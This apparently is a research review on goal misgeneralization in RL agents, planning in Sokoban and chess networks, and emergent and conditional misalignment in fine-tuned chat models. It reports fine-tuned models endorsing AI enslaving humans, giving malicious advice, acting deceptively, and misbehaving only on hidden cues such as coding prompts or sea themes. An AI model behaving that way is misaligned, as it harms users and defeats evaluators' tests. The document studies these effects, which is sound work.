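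Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is roughly what the race account of learning predicts, if F is a coin at the end of the level. The wrong objective persisted more in a second game, where a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The researchers placed the cheese within a region in the top-right corner and made the region larger for each successive agent. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because the penalty for the mistake is smaller in the maze. Running past a coin can lose the agent the whole reward, while heading for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away from it only wastes some steps.

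### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examines one of these maze agents in detail. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same network goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

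To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was:

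- further from the corner in a straight line
- more steps away from the decision square
- further from the decision square in a straight line

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters because an efficient agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps. Cheese behind a wall may be close in a straight line but take many steps to reach. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, which would be a gate of the kind shard theory describes. But the effect is small. Removing straight-line distance from the model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the effect was absent in three and reversed in one.

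The distance from the cheese to the corner had a much larger effect, and leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%. This closely resembles the honesty example. In training, the cheese was always near the corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the cheese when it is near the corner" earned the same reward. The network learned a behaviour between the two, in which the pull towards the cheese weakens as the cheese gets further from the corner. Being near the corner therefore influenced behaviour even though this condition never varied in training.

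A fixed objective could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose the network always values both cheese and corner, and discounts each by its distance. If the cheese is s steps away and the corner t steps away, it goes for the cheese whenever

a·γ^s > b·γ^t

where a and b are the values of the two targets and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. None of these constants changes from maze to maze, yet the choice depends on where things are. This account implies that the network should prefer the cheese more often when the corner is further away. However, the number of steps to the corner predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". That counts somewhat against a fixed balance of this kind, though a weak effect could easily escape such a test.

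The researchers also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were active wherever the cheese was, then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, but also some other information.

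Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. On 13 × 13 mazes, the agent's average probability of taking each step on the direct path to the chosen square was about 0.65, or 0.70 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. At 0.70 per step, it would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

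Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors: a cheese vector, computed from the presence of cheese, and a corner vector, computed from an open path to the extreme top right. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more attracted to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two goals depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. But adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector did almost nothing. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may remove information about the cheese and leave any motivation to pursue it intact.

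The paper concludes that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". The evidence for more than one goal is fairly strong, but it is harder to show that context switches the goals on and off, because a network that detects distant cheese only weakly would behave in much the same way.

### Rules that gain a condition

A tree-harvesting agent shows a condition appearing during training. In an experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid earns one point for every tree it chops down. If n trees remain, and n is below 10, a new one appears with probability

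r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11)

This is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the grid when it makes a mistake.

At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it chopped even when only one to three trees were left, and it wiped out the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid it trained on. A long period with almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually it chopped freely only when there were seven or more. *Reinforcement learning goal misgeneralization* wrongly describes the 256 copies as separate repetitions of the experiment, because one policy controlled them all. However, Shah and colleagues report the same behaviour in other runs.

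The agent learned the unconditional rule first and developed the gate only when that rule began to lose reward. People and networks learned the bug-sorting task in the same order. A single goal of getting as much wood as possible over time would also require sparing the last trees, so this behaviour doesn't show that the agent acquired a second motivation.

The researchers tested the trained agent on grids where every felled tree grew back immediately, so sparing trees only lost points. The agent still spared them when there were six or fewer. This looks like a stored rule that no longer served its purpose, although an agent that planned with an outdated belief about regrowth would do the same.

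In another grid world, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. They then ran it for 200 steps, long enough for it to destroy all the monsters. "Prefer shields" and "prefer shields when monsters are present" would both have done well in training. The agent's behaviour fell between the two, and it kept collecting more shields than it needed after the monsters were gone. One would expect a partial gate like this from the smallest-norm calculation. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and stopped collecting unneeded shields.

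Two other agents seem not to have learned any condition. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tried to collect every key, though half of them were useless. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties. In training, keys had always been scarce and partners had always been reliable, but neither agent's behaviour depended much on these facts.

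These two cases support the expectation that an agent will keep behaving the same way when F first disappears. But they are subject to a selection effect. If an agent had made its behaviour depend on F and had learned nothing to do instead, it would flounder without F, and researchers would classify this as a loss of capability. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to display misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how common it is.

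The agents also learned their games from scratch and had few other behaviours to switch to, whereas the assistant in the honesty example can already flatter. In both cases the universal rule was the harmful one, and the agents would have done better to follow the partner only when the partner was reliable.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Evidence for the general planner that Wentworth expects comes mostly from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had learned the game over 250 million steps. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its developers gave it no explicit model of what its actions would do. Its network has three recurrent layers,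 which run three times before each move.

The researchers trained small linear classifiers to predict from the agent's activations, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

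To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as intended. When they edited the plan for the agent's own movements, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. When they edited the plan for pushing boxes, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%.

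In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar agent's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. The agent also sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and training encourages this pacing.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the planning algorithm to the network's weights and found that 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan. In one of these channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels.

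The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate the first squares of possible paths.
2. Other weights copy the activation to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones let the path turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

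The network applies the same weights at every square, so a short set of rules can handle any layout. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence that the agent learned a compact, reusable method. The architecture helps, however, because this network, unlike the Othello one, doesn't have to learn a separate copy of each rule for each square and can apply the rules repeatedly. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in a second game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

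Shard theorists could also find some support in this algorithm, because each step is a local rule with a trigger, such as "if the path goes right at this square, extend it to the next one". The search consists of many such rules linked together, much as the overview of shard theory describes simple reflexes joining into longer routines.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their agent settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. A mesa-optimizer is Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the plan activations as something like a learned value function, and point out that it differs from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but the plan activations don't represent path length. The agent usually takes short paths because these are the first to connect a box to a target. By exploiting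 this, the researchers got it to choose the longer of two paths. The preference for short paths is therefore a side effect of how the search runs and isn't stored separately as a goal.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a more complex case, the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move, and some attention heads carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

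These results show that the network does more than match patterns on the current board. But Leela's training includes an explicit search through future moves, whose results the network learns to imitate, so this isn't planning that arose from reward alone. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead, and they claim only that the representations of future moves are crucial "in certain board states".

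Later work supports this limit. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead is "highly context-dependent". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles and argues that look-ahead runs normally in these but learned priors override it.

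If so, Leela has both a planner and a set of quick judgments, and the position determines how much each affects the move. This resembles what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness, but it is not evidence of contextual goals, because a good move serves the same purpose whether the network found it by looking ahead or by recognising a pattern.

### Where a planner gets its target

Finding a general planner in a network does not show whether the planner's target is fixed, and the same is true of Wentworth's problem-solving routine. Researchers found only one goal in the Sokoban agent, as expected, because every level rewards the same thing and so training did not encourage a second goal. The agent's path-building weights start from whichever activations mark a target, so a gate earlier in the network could determine which squares are marked.

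Editing one activation out of 32,768 often redirected the maze network, which gives some idea of how little that gate would have to change. But Mini and colleagues did not test whether that network plans. The evidence for several goals comes from different agents than the evidence for planning, and the agents with several goals could be less sophisticated.

A modified Sokoban could combine the two. Researchers would first train an agent on levels with red and blue targets, where the colour of the floor determines which targets earn reward. The agent would need a gate to do this, and the methods of Taufeeque and colleagues could show whether it uses the same path-building weights for both target colours. The researchers would then continue training on levels with a white floor, where only red targets earn reward, and finally test the agent on the original floors. If it still pursued blue targets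 on the floor where they had earned reward, the new training would have added a rule for white floors and left the old gate in place. If it pursued red targets on every floor, training in one context would have changed the goal in all of them.

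## Whether training prefers the gated or the general solution

Fine-tuning a chat model on a single kind of situation is closer to the honesty example than training an agent on a game. The most direct test comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, who trained a version of the same bad behaviour that depends on context and one that doesn't, and compared the two. (This is Edward Turner, not the shard theorist Alex Turner.)

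In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour of this kind that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict it.

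According to a referee's summary of the later *Nature* version, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the broad misalignment doesn't appear if the user deliberately asks for insecure code. The model writes insecure code either way, but it only wrongs the user if the user didn't ask for it. This suggests that the model generalizes something like the attitude behind the code.

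A model can fit narrow harmful data by behaving badly only in that domain (the *narrow solution*) or by behaving badly everywhere (the *general solution*). If every training example is about code, both fit equally well, just as both honesty policies did. But the narrow solution leaves the chat model's other behaviour unchanged, so one might have expected fine-tuning to find it first.

### Training the narrow solution

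*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a 2025 research update on the project, gives most of the experimental details. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of subtly harmful medical advice written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, about 60% of the model's answers to new medical questions contained bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

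Researchers first tried to prevent general misalignment by mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data. The general solution gets those examples wrong, so the gated solution fits the data better. Even so, models became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad advice. With a smaller share, the models learned neither solution well.

A penalty on changed behaviour worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, and kept the structure as similar as possible. During fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions on these parallel examples had moved from the original chat model's predictions. Their measure was the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q over the next word is

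KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The full training loss was then

L = L(bad medical advice) + λ · KL(other domains)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The results were as follows:

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
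| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, some models showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Training had taught these models the general solution and suppressed it just enough for them to pass the test. The comparisons below use only models that stayed narrow after scaling.

The researchers trained a narrow and a general version of three additions to the model: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. Each acted on layer 24 of 48. The steering vector is the most informative about size. It has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model that Soligo's 2025 talk on the work uses as an example. It can't contain a gate, because the model adds the same vector whatever the input is. Yet the narrow vector made the model give bad medical advice without changing its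 answers to general questions.

The later layers must therefore supply the condition, presumably by using that direction mainly when they compose medical answers. So a network can represent either the narrow or the general solution with the same number of parameters, less than a millionth of its total. This result strongly favours shard theory on capacity.

### Loss, norm and noise

Training nevertheless prefers the general solution. To find out why, the researchers scaled each fine-tuned addition to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data at each one. The narrow versions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general versions' lowest.

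They also tested how well each version tolerates noise. If x is the vector or adapter matrix and y is random noise perpendicular to it, the perturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

When y is as long as x, this turns x towards a random direction without changing its length. The loss rose more for the narrow version at every noise level and for all three kinds of addition. So norm and volume both favour the general solution here, as far as noise can measure volume.

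Finally, the researchers took narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the adapters went back to the general solution. A small gate therefore exists in this experiment, but gradient descent favours the solution without it.

One commenter on the update thought the difference in loss was unsurprising, because the narrow version was trained to minimise a penalty as well as the original loss, and a solution that has to satisfy both will usually do somewhat worse on the original task. This is a fair objection to the loss comparison, since the best possible narrow solution might have a lower loss than the one the researchers found. The reversion is harder to explain this way, because once the penalty was gone, gradient descent could have made the model better at giving bad medical advice while keeping the gate, but it removed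 the gate.

The reversion depends on the pressures in training. When the researchers added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, it eventually learned the narrow one. Other attempts to find a comparably good narrow solution without a penalty have failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in the hope of reaching a different low-loss solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

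As a partial exception, Soligo mentions in the discussion of the update that an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 can learn a narrow solution, although the model then gives little bad medical advice. Adapters in the central layers produce the strongest general misalignment. Perhaps a change late in the network comes after most of the computation that makes misalignment general, though nobody seems to have tested this.

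Training on very little data also produced narrow solutions. A rank-1 adapter stayed narrow when trained repeatedly on about four examples, and a rank-32 adapter did so with 15 to 25. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some of them gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. This resembles the crossover between memorising and generalising in modular addition, and it would make sense for the larger adapter to need more examples to reach it. But five examples sometimes made the rank-1 adapter generally misaligned, so the boundary isn't sharp.

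### A direction that pretraining supplies

The general solution may be efficient for reasons unrelated to gates, which confounds the comparison. Soligo and colleagues found that the general version changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow version of the same norm does. It also moves the model about twice as far from the original chat model in KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. They suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that is unusually effective at changing what later layers do.

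If so, the general solution has a low norm partly because a small push in that direction has a large effect. Pretraining would have built the direction because many texts describe people who are bad in several ways. A villain in a novel who poisons people probably also lies and steals, while few texts describe someone who is kind and honest on every subject except medicine.

Some evidence suggests that the direction exists before fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model and found a feature whose activity rose notably more after fine-tuning on incorrect data than on correct data.

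One commenter made the same point more bluntly, saying that comparing "be misaligned" with "if medical then be misaligned" begs the question, because it assumes that bad medical advice and bad political opinions belong to one concept, when the interesting problem is why the model has such a concept at all. In the commenter's example, someone who trained a child to punch doctors might not expect the child to kick cats as well, though another commenter definitely did expect this.

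Testing a harmless habit could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a model to end its medical answers with a question, then compare a version that does this only for medicine with one that does it for everything. Pretraining presumably doesn't link this habit to many other behaviours. If the general version still had a lower loss at a lower norm, the gate itself would probably be responsible. If the difference mostly disappeared, the earlier medical result would be due to the concept of misalignment and would provide little evidence about gates.

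Soligo says in the talk that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that the researchers have not tested whether these measures can predict how a new model will generalise. The researchers also did no pretraining experiments, so the role of pretraining is still a hypothesis.

### How a gate could raise the loss

A general rule might be simpler than a gated one, but it is less clear why it should fit the training data better. Every training question was medical, so a gate that opened for all of them would have produced the same answers as the general rule. One of the researchers suggested in the discussion that the gate sometimes fails to open, which would explain the general rule's better fit.

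The loss for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word in the training example. This punishes confident mistakes severely. Suppose a model without a gate gives each bad word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is

−ln(0.5) = 0.693

Suppose a gated model gives it 0.6 when the gate opens, but only 0.001 when the gate misses, because the original chat model would almost never write such a word. Its loss is 0.511 in the first case and 6.908 in the second. If the gate misses in a fraction m of cases, the average is

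(1 − m) · 0.511 + m · 6.908

The gated model's average loss exceeds the ungated model's 0.693 once the miss rate m is above about 2.85%. At a 5% miss rate its loss is 0.831, even though it still gives the bad words a higher average probability than the ungated model does, 0.57 compared with 0.5. The probabilities are invented, but they show how a gate that is right 95% of the time could have a higher loss than no gate.

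Another commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that treating unclear cases as medical wouldn't make them say they want to invite Hitler to dinner. The objection seems strong for ordinary fine-tuning, where nothing penalises a gate for opening too often. It is weaker for the narrow models in this experiment, because the penalty covered questions in other domains that closely resembled the medical ones, and a gate that opened too readily would have incurred it.

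A reply to the objection based the argument on the model's uncertainty instead of outright misses. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and the model may not know whether dental questions are among those that should get bad advice. If it is 95% sure that they are, it has to leave a little probability for a good answer. A model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't have to do this, so its loss is slightly lower.

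Hedging, however, raises the loss much less than missing the gate does. If the model is 95% confident and splits its probability accordingly, the loss on a bad word rises by only about 0.05. Missing the gate in 5% of cases raises the average loss by about 0.31, if the bad word has a probability of 0.5 when the gate is open. An ideal model would also hedge mainly at the start of an answer. During training, each prediction is conditioned on the earlier words of the example, so once the answer has begun to go wrong, good advice becomes unlikely and little hedging is needed. Real adapters may be much less efficient than an ideal model, but the argument from confidence alone predicts a fairly small advantage.

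The commenter who replied acknowledged that this was only a hypothesis. If it is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when it is unclear whether a question is medical. Researchers could check this, but the update reports no such measurements.

The sceptical commenter offered a more general version of the idea, which doesn't require the gate to keep misfiring. Any policy has good and bad versions, and training on a complicated policy may spend a long time among the bad ones. Training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner, so the simple policy may perform better at any given point in training, even if both could eventually perform equally well.

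A commenter in the discussion also suggested that changes of personality are "order 0" and conditional rules are "order 1". An order-0 change shifts the output in the same way for every input, while an order-1 change requires the model to find a relation between input and output. The commenter had found it much easier to make a model more helpful, or make it follow a certain format, than to make it answer well only when the user gives a password. This fits the finding that small networks often learn a constant answer before they learn to use their inputs.

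As the commenter recognised, the distinction isn't entirely clean, because a personality can itself contain a condition. A model that has learned the character of someone who games its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones without learning a separate rule for each. If that is right, an order-0 change could install a context-dependent motivation, as long as pretraining had already made the condition part of the character.

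### Whether small adapters cause the effect

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, proposed that emergent misalignment happens because adapters are too small. A low-rank adapter has little room to build new features for a task, so it may instead amplify existing ones and change the model's personality. If they are right, a model with enough trainable parameters should learn to write insecure code without that change in personality.

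*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested the idea with adapters of 18 ranks, from 2 to 512, and three training runs for each rank. It predicted that misalignment would be low at the smallest ranks, where the adapter can't learn much, and would fall again at the largest. The results roughly matched this prediction. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50, while the loss on new insecure-code examples fell steadily as the rank rose.

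The evidence is quite weak, though. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck, accounted for most of the effect. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment was also still statistically significant at high ranks, which shouldn't happen if lack of capacity were the only cause.

Two features of the method could have caused part of the decline. Models that had learned the coding task better more often answered ordinary questions with code snippets, and the scoring excluded answers that were not coherent enough. The researchers also had to store the model at lower numerical precision for ranks above 192 to fit it into memory. Misalignment rates at high and low ranks may therefore not be comparable.

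The medical experiments suggest that lack of capacity is not the main reason training prefers the general solution. A single steering vector was enough to represent the narrow solution, and a rank-32 adapter, with 32 times as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter on the same matrix, still reverted to the general one. But the experiments compared only a few sizes, and a larger adapter might make the narrow solution easier to find.

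### How general the general solution is

The 40% figure suggests that the general solution isn't the same as behaving badly in every situation. Johnson, a critic of the idea of emergent misalignment, argues that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are fairly similar, and that misalignment spreads as any other learned concept would, in proportion to how closely the model's concepts are connected. Soligo replied to a sceptic that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from advising someone to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband, even if both are advice.

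Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this kind of closeness by averaging the original model's activations over the harmful training prompts, then calculating how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero.

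Individual answers are less predictable than this figure suggests, because Li and colleagues calculated it from average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, prompts that leave more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, so that freedom may explain part of the pattern. It doesn't seem to explain the pattern for insecure code.

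The smallest-norm calculation suggests that the adapter's effect should decline gradually with distance from the medical training examples. These examples all have some features found in most conversations, such as a user asking for help, and others found in only some, such as a request for advice or a reference to the body. An adapter that relies a little on each feature will have its full effect on medical questions, a smaller effect on other requests for advice and perhaps very little on a request to sort a list. The unpenalised solution may therefore be a wide, soft gate rather than no gate.

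The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every comparison, by an average of 52.5%. If the models had simply learned to behave badly, the format should have made less difference.

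These results also limit the claim that training on different harmful datasets produces the same internal direction. Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In the medically trained model, removing the medical direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

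So there may be several general solutions, each generalizing from its own training data. This weakens the idea that training always finds one central concept of evil, but it isn't evidence that training prefers the narrow solution, since each of these models still misbehaved outside its training domain.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. When they told the original models to act as an evil assistant, harmfulness had an average correlation of only −0.08 with distance from the training data, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlation for the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in one and −0.66 in another, where fine-tuning gave almost the same figure, −0.65. The result is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning always has the same effect as an evil prompt, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a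 persona that some prompts bring out more than others.

Even details that don't affect a question's meaning can change the outcome. When Li and colleagues added random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of eight standard test questions, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, but a direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts predicted them moderately well, which suggests that the variation isn't just noise. Something in the network is turning the behaviour up and down based on a condition that no person would have chosen.

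Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that answer length is another surface feature that matters. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples appeared to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, and the recovery was much slower than it had first appeared.

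The researchers studied only one model closely, and they did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their paper's title is somewhat stronger than their evidence. They also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment there. Fine-tuning made the models more likely to give harmful answers to harmless questions but left their responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. The models had therefore not learned to behave badly everywhere, even though they behaved badly far outside the subject they were trained on.

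## When training data teach a language model to switch by context

When every training example contains bad medical advice, the data don't show the model when not to give it. Developers seldom train on data like that. They combine many sources, and any harmful examples are usually a small part of the mixture. Training on such a mixture favours learning a gate, because behaving badly everywhere would raise the model's loss on the harmless examples.

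Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total, depending on the training mixture. The researchers then asked the models eight standard questions from research on emergent misalignment, and a sea-themed version of each.

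With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On the sea-themed versions that the paper highlights, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that one suggestion for making money was to steal cargo from ships.

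This is *conditional misalignment*, bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the harmful training data. Stealing cargo has nothing to do with recipes, so the model had learned something much broader than "poison the fish". It also responded to the sea in general, though fish dishes were the only harmful case in training. The model seems to have learned to behave badly in general when such cues appear, instead of learning only to poison fish dishes.

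The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

### Insecure code among ordinary chat

In the recipe data, the harmful and harmless examples had the same form. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed two very different kinds of data: insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat questions. They asked the eight standard questions with and without a coding-style system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

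| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt, at all mixes up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Strikingly little benign data is enough to teach this switch. In earlier experiments, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions after training on insecure code alone. Replacing a tenth of the code with chat nearly eliminated these answers, but the model still responded strongly to the coding prompt.

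The smallest-norm calculation can explain this. If a unit has weight b on F (here, signs of code) and weight a on a property common to all text, the harmful examples require a + b = 1, and the smallest solution is a = b = ½. Benign chat adds a second requirement, that the unit output 0 when only the common property is present:

a = 0

This makes b equal to 1, which is a complete gate. The proportion of benign examples doesn't appear in either equation, so 10% should work as well as 80% if training continues until the model fits both kinds of data.

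The same unit can be used to predict what happens when a developer trains a model on insecure code and then tries to repair it with benign chat. Training on the code leaves a = b = ½. Training on the chat then reduces a to 0 but can't change b, because gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, and F is 0 in every chat example. The model should therefore still respond to code at half strength, however much chat it is trained on.

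Dubiński and colleagues tried this with up to 10,000 chat examples. Part of the switch survived in GPT-4o, but far less than half. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), mostly to two of the questions. A coding prompt that asks for someone's one wish presumably shares some features with ordinary chat, so the benign training would have weakened part of the gate too. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model.

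### A cue that is present in every example

These models could learn their gates from a contrast in the data, but the honesty example has no such contrast, since F was present in all 1,000 training situations. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) comes close to testing that case. Saxena fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice. Every prompt ended with an instruction to write the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every training answer followed it.

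The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of general questions with the instruction and 0.0–1.0% without it, even though they had never seen a benign example. Adding benign medical advice to the training data made little difference. The same kind of fine-tuning without tags produced rates of 9.5–23.5%. So a network can learn to make a behaviour depend almost entirely on a feature that never varied in training.

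The norm calculation allows for this if the network represents the tag instruction much more strongly than whatever else the prompts have in common. A simpler explanation may be that the gate depends on the model's own first word as much as on the prompt. In training, harmful words always came after an opening tag that the model had just written. When a user doesn't ask for tags, the answer begins differently, so the model is continuing a kind of text it wasn't fine-tuned on.

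Rephrasing the instruction for one model still triggered misaligned answers, but less often. The rate fell from 21.8% to 10–11%, which was still far above the rate without any instruction. The strength of the gate also varied by subject. Models trained on risky financial advice with the same tags gave 6–16% misaligned answers without the instruction and 21–40% with it. Saxena attributes this to the overlap between financial concepts and general knowledge, but did not test that explanation. The work is a short preprint by one researcher and covers only adapters, so it needs replication.

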